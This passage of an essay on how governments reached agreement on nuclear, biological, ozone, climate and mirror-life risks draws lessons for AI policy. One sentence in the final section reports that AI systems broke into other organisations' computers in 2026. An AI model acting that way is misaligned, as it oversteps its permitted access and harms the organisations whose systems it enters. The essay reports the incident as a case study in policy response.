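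Negotiators finished the text in ten days of talks in Moscow that July. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviets got a treaty without inspectors, while the Americans got relief from criticism abroad and some pressure on countries that hadn't yet built a bomb. Kennedy cared about that pressure more than most of his advisers cared about fallout. At a meeting in 1962, according to the notes, everyone but the president thought radiation in milk was "no real problem". Both countries could keep testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on the condition that the United States would do so. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

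The treaty worked very well as a remedy for fallout. Békés (2018) argues in *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that it deserves a place among the great environmental agreements, even though France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to control arms. Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Public concern fell once the treaty had reduced fallout, the part of the danger that people could measure at home. In the polls Boyer cited, the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the most urgent problem dropped from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964, although the arsenals were still growing.

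### The bargain over who may have the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy said that by the 1970s the United States might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany getting nuclear weapons, and about an American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would run together. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, had already told the Soviet ambassador that the two powers feared different countries but "would both be better off if none of them developed nuclear weapons".

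That common interest took six years to become a treaty. When Rusk raised the idea with NATO allies in December 1962, France and West Germany had reservations, and the Soviets took the proposed shared fleet as proof that Washington wasn't serious. Khrushchev showed no interest in the subject at the 1963 Moscow talks. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and the Americans let the fleet proposal lapse. In 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts, and governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. The Office of the Historian traces the treaty to Rusk's initiative. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* claims only that the conferences "contributed to" the text, which is more plausible than the claim that they laid its foundations.

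The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear materials. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. The superpowers gained most, because they kept all their weapons while the treaty barred other members from acquiring any. Countries without the bomb gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one, which many thought worth having even on unequal terms.

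Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American and Soviet guarantees to allies and the cost of a bomb programme. The treaty's promise of disarmament has been much less effective. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine countries for failing to disarm, and the International Court of Justice rejected the case two years later, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

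The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of the 1940s were meant to solve the whole problem of nuclear weapons at once, including through international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The agreements of the 1960s each covered a small part of the problem where the superpowers' interests already overlapped, and under most of them each side could verify the other's compliance without entering its territory.

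### How an American theory reached Moscow

The best example of experts' influence is the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Some American specialists concluded that such defences would make everyone less safe, although most people, including most Soviet officials in the mid-1960s, thought it obvious that a country should defend itself if it could. The specialists had two reasons. First, a rival would build more missiles to overwhelm a good defence. Second, the defence would work best against the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first.

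Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces how this idea passed from the Americans who developed it into a treaty. Adler calls these Americans an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised specialists, often across borders, who share a view of a problem and advise governments on it. Their community began within the United States and included physicists who had advised Eisenhower and economists such as Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies with some interests in common might bargain. Since nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, their ideas rested on models and reasoning rather than experience. In Adler's account, the US government chose these ideas over rival ones as the basis for its negotiating position. The ideas then spread to Soviet specialists and officials, and in 1972 the two countries wrote them into the ABM Treaty, which limited each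 to two small missile defence sites.

Adler also found that the specialists were a loose alliance of factions, united mainly against common opponents. They could be effective without agreeing on everything, but they needed a government willing to listen. It helped that they were American, because the American government had to make the first offer.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. Rani tests each step separately in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, relying mostly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. There is strong evidence that American scientists changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further private meetings with American scientists. He could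 hardly have had those meetings without the contacts made through Pugwash. The evidence that Soviet leaders then listened to him and his colleagues is thin. The scientists had access to the leadership, and Soviet diplomats later used the American argument, but diplomats may use an argument because the other side likes it. Soviet leaders may instead have agreed to give up missile defence because they had decided it didn't work. Rani considers this about as likely as the explanation that the scientists persuaded them.

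It is plausible that Pugwash influenced the ABM Treaty, more so than the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even then, it seems to have helped most when Soviet leaders already wanted an agreement with Washington and needed a subject for one.

### The nuclear taboo, and how deep it goes

The most important agreement about nuclear weapons may be an unwritten one against using them. No country has used them in war since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without them. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, and that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as a separate, abhorrent category whose use was almost unthinkable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes the definition of such a taboo as "a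 particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition".

No such prohibition existed in August 1945, when most Americans approved of the bombing. In a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes the prohibition's growth to a worldwide grassroots movement, Cold War power politics and the efforts of countries without nuclear weapons. On this account, the petitions after Bravo didn't stop the tests, but they mattered because they made the bomb politically harder to use.

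Survey experiments cast doubt on how far the public shares the nuclear taboo. In one, Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the same target. Few chose the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but a small majority preferred it when its chance of success was 90% and the conventional strike's was 70%, according to an early report in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). Most of those who still chose the conventional strike feared setting a precedent and did not object on moral grounds.

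In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino described a war in which Iran had attacked the United States, and asked Americans whether they would rather lose many soldiers in an invasion or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. When the bomb would kill two million civilians, fewer than half preferred it, but just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered it, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Americans seem to find it easier to regret a past bombing than to oppose a new one. In 2015, only 2.9% said that the United States should have dropped many more bombs on Japan, down from 22.7% in 1945, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

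These answers come from one country and concern hypothetical wars, and presidents know things that survey respondents don't. Tannenwald's claim is mainly about leaders, so it could still be true. But the answers weaken the idea that public revulsion would stop a leader who wanted to use the bomb. Sagan and Valentino think public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" in wartime. If they are right, eight decades without nuclear use depended more on a few governments' habits and fears than on a consensus among their citizens.

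### The second round: 1982 to 1987

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s. Relations between the superpowers were bad, the Soviet Union had aimed new missiles at Western Europe, and NATO was about to install American ones in response. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in European capitals, and in June 1982 up to a million gathered in New York to demand a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear arsenals.

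That year the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks worked out that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to darken the sky. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study of the consequences in the journal *Science*. In their main scenario, smoke from burning cities and forests blocked so much sunlight that inland temperatures fell far below freezing for months, even in summer. They called this nuclear winter. People would starve even in countries that had not been bombed, and an attacker might destroy itself even if nobody fired back.

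Their model was simple, with no oceans and no seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model, found much milder cooling, and thought an apocalyptic outcome very unlikely. Other researchers have since found severe and lasting effects again, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up. So nuclear winter was a forecast from disputed calculations, unlike the ash on the *Lucky Dragon*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* considers nuclear winter a better comparison for AI than a nuclear attack, because the harm would spread through connected systems in uncertain ways.

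Research on nuclear winter influenced Soviet leaders, if Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, remembered correctly. He said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to him and his colleagues. Because Soviet scientists had run their own version, he didn't have to rely on the American results. Gorbachev also credited Pugwash scientists with shaping his views, according to the *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. Retired statesmen have reasons to describe themselves as open to science, but two of his advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had taken part in such contacts. In 1986 Velikhov helped American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, nearly 24 years after Kennedy had rejected the black boxes.

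Television reached far more people than *Science*. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors sicken in the surrounding countryside. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found that their opinions on nuclear policy changed very little. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman likewise found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change what they wanted done about it. Many viewers presumably already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film recommended no policy.

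President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* some weeks before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded both that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. American missiles were already arriving in Europe the month the film aired, and three days after the broadcast the Soviets walked out of the talks on them. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so the film can't have converted him, though it may have strengthened that dislike.

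Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using the sentence since 1982, but the two leaders had not said it together before. The joint declaration gave their governments something closer to common knowledge, since each had now committed itself in front of the other and the world. It didn't require them to remove any missiles. At their next meeting, in Reykjavik in 1986, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether but couldn't agree because of Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space.

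The narrower treaty they signed on 8 December 1987, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries went on to destroy 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. It was the first time they had agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also accepted foreign inspectors at Soviet bases, which every Soviet leader since Stalin had resisted.

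Admirers of Reagan's firmness point out that the treaty followed his own 1981 proposal and that the Soviets accepted it only after NATO had installed its missiles. Those who credit scientists and protesters reply that Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks. Both are probably partly right. The missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade, but it would not have accepted those terms without Gorbachev's different ideas about security and a weak Soviet economy.

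The table sets the main events beside the agreements that followed them, though an event did not necessarily cause the agreement in its row.

| Event | What it made visible | Who changed position | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Fallout in fish, and later in milk and teeth | The Japanese public and Nehru; Eisenhower wavered | A pause in testing, 1958 to 1961 |
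| First Pugwash conference, July 1957 | Common ground between scientists of the two blocs | Some Soviet scientists, on missile defence, from 1964 | ABM Treaty, 1972, with Pugwash's share in dispute |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | How close war could come, and how slowly leaders communicated | Khrushchev, who accepted a limited test ban in 1963 | Hotline, June 1963; Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 |
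| China's first test, October 1964 | That more countries would build the bomb | Washington, on the NATO fleet; Moscow, on a joint text | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 |
| Nuclear winter papers, 1982 and 1983 | A calculated danger to countries outside the war | Gorbachev, by his own later account | Geneva statement, November 1985 |
| *The Day After*, November 1983 | What a nuclear war might do to an American town | Few viewers, on policy | Nothing that anyone can trace to it |
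| Gorbachev takes power, March 1985 | Soviet willingness to admit inspectors | The Soviet leadership | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, December 1987 |

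## Other dangers: biological weapons, gene splicing, ozone, climate and mirror life

Nuclear weapons are an awkward model for agreeing on a danger in advance, because almost nobody outside the bomb project knew about them until the United States had used them. Specialists gave more advance warning about biological weapons, gene splicing, the ozone layer, the climate and, most recently, mirror life. Governments acted on some of these warnings within two years, but global emissions are still close to their record high six decades after the first official warning about the climate. The strength of the evidence explains little of this difference.

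### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

Germ warfare had already killed many thousands of people in China during the Second World War, when Japan's army spread plague and other diseases there. But American officials gave the scientists responsible immunity in return for their data, and few people in the West heard about the attacks for decades. By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons programmes, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons, and the United States had not ratified it.

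In 1967 about 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped organise the petition, appealed to people who cared mainly about American power by arguing that biological weapons might one day kill as many people as a nuclear weapon at a fraction of the price. He concluded that a country that already had nuclear weapons should not show everyone else how to make biological ones.

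On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the toxin decision to Meselson alone, which is probably too generous, since several government departments had been arguing over the options. The armed forces did not rely on the weapons they stood to lose. Nixon told a speechwriter that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

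Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests two other motives for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. He was under attack for the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and defence planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but Nixon implied that they weren't worth having by giving them up. If this is right, the US government helped bring about an agreement by playing the danger down.

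The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, five years after the scientists' petition. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet government then cheated. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson found their explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in the 1990s and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant.

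Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found the old weapons buildings abandoned. Nixon's announcement had been true, but Soviet officials had no trusted way to verify it for 22 years.

### Gene splicing: scientists police themselves

In 1973 two biologists in California, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one fear that followed, that a common laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes might spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere, in a letter in *Science*, to put off the most worrying experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. Nobody had fallen ill,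 and the signatories admitted that the danger was only potential. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They ranked gene-splicing experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier work, they also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

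Two years is very fast, and several things helped. The biologists who called for the pause were the ones it would affect, mostly by delaying their work for some months. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, and there was hardly any industry to object. The scientists also had reason to fear the consequences of not acting. One of the four participants who were not scientists recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if an escaped organism did harm.

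This participant adds that when many of the meeting's leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later, they concluded that it had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately confined it to safety. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises critics' case that the narrow agenda was self-serving, because scientists kept ethical and social questions out to persuade the public to leave control to them. The organisers also left out deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat at the time, partly to use the new genetic techniques to make germs that resisted antibiotics. Misuse was probably the more serious danger, although the biologists at the meeting could hardly have stopped the Soviet government.

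The scientists' agreement didn't settle the public debate either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and members of Congress proposed laws, none of which passed. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", Distillations recounts. The feared diseases never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. But the guidelines have lasted. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards.

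### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they were stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were stable enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer matters because it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

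Americans began buying fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in them. Most European governments did much less. Scientists then became less worried for a while. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 15% in 1979 to less than 5% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring. It did not limit CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

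Two months later three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive (2024), and nine months later, on 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

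The negotiators knew less than people now tend to assume. Laboratory work had shown that chlorine destroys ozone, and measurements showed that CFCs were accumulating in the air. But nobody had convincingly measured a loss of ozone outside Antarctica, and scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the hole there. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the dangers "rested on scientific theories rather than on proven facts". The proof came within weeks, in October 1987, when an Antarctic expedition identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the hole, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

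IISD thinks the discovery of the hole spurred governments on, while Benedick describes the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to harmful events. Both can be right. Negotiators could not yet blame the hole on CFCs, but it made ozone loss front-page news and showed that the atmosphere could change much faster than the models predicted. Still, governments had already spent years on the science and had a convention to build on.

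The industry was also unusually easy to persuade to accept limits. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone had 25% of the market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. American companies had already lost the spray-can business at home, so they had reason to want foreign competitors to face limits too.

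Still, the science had not convinced the companies. In 1987 DuPont's representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The substitutes weren't ready for sale, and DuPont had neglected its research on them for several years because customers would not pay more while CFCs stayed cheap. The treaty helped create a market for the substitutes. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out.

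Reagan disliked regulation, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that Americans could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The National Security Archive's documents show that Reagan's economic advisers, who had calculated that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, helped win the cabinet argument for controls.

The limits in the 1987 treaty were too weak to save the ozone layer, but governments had designed it so that they could tighten them as evidence came in. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the restricted chemicals in industrial countries and to create a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is recovering.

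### Climate: scientific agreement without matching action

Scientists warned about the climate before they warned about the ozone layer. In 1965 scientists advising President Johnson said that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might noticeably change the climate by 2000. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that has held up well.

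In 1988 two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has become the standard model for turning expert consensus into government consensus. Every few years hundreds of scientists review the published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own, and draft a report. Government delegates then go through the report's summary line by line until nobody objects, though the scientists can reject wording that the evidence doesn't support. The process is slow and tends to produce cautious language, but a government that has approved the summary finds it hard to dispute the science afterwards. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that humans had caused most of the recent warming. In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal", and governments including Saudi Arabia, China and the United States accepted the word.

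The IPCC does not recommend policies, which governments have found much harder to agree on. They copied the method that had worked for ozone, adopting a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with emissions limits in Kyoto in 1997. But the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country sets its own target, and there is no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. The agreements and cheaper clean energy have probably slowed the rise, but have not yet reversed it.

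Coal and oil companies had far more to lose than DuPont, and some paid to make climate science look unsettled. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method to the tobacco industry, which learned in the 1950s that it didn't have to prove cigarettes safe as long as it kept the question open. A few of the same scientists worked on both issues. The George C. Marshall Institute, which disputed climate science, began in 1984 to defend Reagan's plan for missile defence in space.

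In an internal plan drafted for the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, some campaigners defined victory as when average citizens recognised the "uncertainties" in climate science. By then, Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately for about two decades, as Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023. Journalists made the campaign easier by trying to be fair. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that about half the articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to it and the view that it was purely natural.

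Organised efforts to cast doubt on climate science probably delayed action in the United States by years. They cannot be the whole explanation, because countries where few people doubted the science also kept burning coal and oil. Fossil fuels supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, and a country that cut its emissions would pay the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else. Banning CFCs was easier because it required little more of people than buying a different refrigerator.

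Many campaigners hoped that the public would support action on climate change once it knew how strongly scientists agreed. Cook and colleagues (2013) found that 97% of the abstracts that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to humans, but most Americans thought scientists were much more divided. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that correcting this mistake works as a "gateway", because people who learn of the consensus become surer that warming is real and man-made, then worry more, and then support action. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, objected that people accept or reject such messages according to what their political group believes, and that years of publicity for the consensus had done little to reduce the political divide.

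Experiments support the first step of the gateway and cast doubt on the last one. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. A single message about the consensus moderately changed what people thought scientists believed (by about half a standard deviation), but changed their own beliefs much less (by about an eighth). In the largest international test, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) gave such messages to more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Participants became slightly more convinced and slightly more worried, but the messages did not directly increase their support for public action. The messages also worked on conservatives and on people who distrusted climate scientists, which counts against Kahan's objection.

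People also underestimate how willing others are to help. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. So most people may agree on a danger and on paying to reduce it without knowing that they are the majority. Telling them costs little and might help, but agreeing to pay in a survey is much easier than paying a tax.

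### Mirror life: the newest warning

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Mirror life* means organisms in which all of this is reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that a mirror organism could be created in 10 to 30 years.

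In December 2024, 38 scientists from China, India, the United States and several other countries published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). The paper explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in people, animals and plants almost unopposed. It would not need to be adapted to any particular host. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the predators that eat bacteria might leave it alone. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of all plant and animal species.

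The idea was old. Smith's *Opening remarks* to a later workshop list a 1992 letter in *Science* that had already made the point about immunity. But nobody had worked through the risks in detail. Most of the 38 scientists began as sceptics, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect. Experiments show that immune systems have trouble cutting up mirror proteins and don't reliably make antibodies against them. Nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, and doing so would require creating the feared organism. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on the subject at the request of a fund that supports discussion of the danger. National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that participants disagreed about how well a mirror cell would survive in nature and how immune systems would respond,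 and that one said significant evidence was missing.

Despite this, experts largely agree on what to do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe think nobody should create mirror bacteria. They can agree without agreeing on the size of the danger because they would give up little. Mirror molecules may make useful, long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells, and Adamala and colleagues asked for no new limits on that research. They wanted funders to refuse work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and governments to stop anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins.

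International bodies took up the warning quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026, WHO accepted in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm". In July 2026, GCBR Organization Updates reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", though neither group can commit its government.

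The firmest measure so far is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. This ban is one line in a footnote to a much broader policy on dangerous germs. According to another footnote, stopping all such work in the country would need a new law, because the policy does not cover private money. The policy also leaves people free to design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

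No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and scientists were divided over whether to ban the research at this stage, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on new American rules for high-risk pathogen research. They disagree mainly about where the research should stop. Some would stop before making a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, because it might lead to a mirror cell that copies itself. Others think many obstacles to such a cell would remain even then. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A group with American, South African, European and Chinese co-chairs is working on recommendations to governments, according to the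 Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

### The conditions for agreement

| | Biological weapons | Gene splicing | Ozone | Climate | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warning | Petition, 1967 | Letter in *Science*, 1974 | Paper in *Nature*, 1974 | Report to the US president, 1965 | Article in *Science*, 2024 |
| Evidence when governments or funders acted | Secret weapons trials | None of actual harm | Sound chemistry; a hole with no proven cause | Strong, and stronger with each treaty | Indirect |
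| Who had to give something up | Armed forces of a few countries | A small field of biologists | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A handful of laboratories |
| Cost of giving it up | Low for nuclear powers | Months of delay | Moderate, with substitutes in prospect | Very high at first | Low |
| Checks | None that worked | Conditions on grants | Reported data and trade limits | Reports, without penalties | Conditions on American grants |
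| Result | Treaty, 1972; Soviet cheating | Guidelines, 1976 | Treaty, 1987; ozone recovering | Treaties of 1992, 1997 and 2015; emissions still high | American funding ban, 2026; no treaty |
| Time to first formal measure | 5 years | 2 years | 13 years to a treaty | 27 years | 19 months |

Scientists and funders moved fastest on gene splicing and mirror life, where the evidence was thinnest, and action has fallen furthest short on climate, where it was strongest. The value of what people had to give up seems to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. People will give up something of little value on weak evidence, but they want a great deal of proof before they give up cheap energy. Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but it has no obvious substitute, and its developers expect far more from it than anyone expected from aerosol sprays. The Carnegie Endowment draws a similar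 contrast between mirror bacteria, which seem to offer almost nothing, and nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

Five cases can't prove that having little to give up produces agreement. They differ in too many ways, and they are famous partly because they make good stories. Leaded petrol fits the pattern badly. When public-health specialists warned against it in 1925, one American company dominated the market for the additive and engineers already knew of alternatives. Yet the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. A fair test would also have to include the warnings that everyone ignored and later forgot because nothing happened, but nobody has a list of those.

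It is also hard to tell whether an agreement prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway. For ozone, scientists can measure the chlorine in the air and calculate what would have happened without the treaty, but nobody can do the same for the gene-splicing rules. The agreement on mirror life is untested because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

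## Do shocks produce agreement? Past crises and the AI incidents of 2026

The scientists who warned about mirror life want governments to act before anyone gets hurt, but many people in AI policy expect governments to agree only after something has gone badly wrong. Political scientists have studied whether disasters change policy, though mostly within single countries. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, which was a small test of whether AI incidents lead governments to agree.

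### When attention becomes policy

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon used the term *focusing event* for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem up a government's list of concerns. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies can't settle on their version of events before critics hear the news. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will have any effect.

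He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents in the United States, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. Large events usually attracted attention, but what Congress discussed depended on who testified. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers proposed ways to prevent damage next time. Hurricanes had no comparable group of specialists, so the testimony was mostly about relief for the victims. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake damage, but it didn't create one for windstorms until 2004, although hurricanes strike the country far more often.

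It also mattered whether people could see the harm. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Television showed dying seabirds and otters, and nobody could dispute where the oil had come from. Congress, which had been arguing about an oil-spill law for about 14 years, passed one 17 months after the accident.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, ten years earlier, was much more ambiguous. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power said this proved that reactors were unsafe, while the industry said it proved that the safety systems worked. The accident didn't settle the argument, because each side could fit it into what it already believed. The existing regulator did tighten its rules, and the power companies founded an organisation to inspect one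 another's plants.

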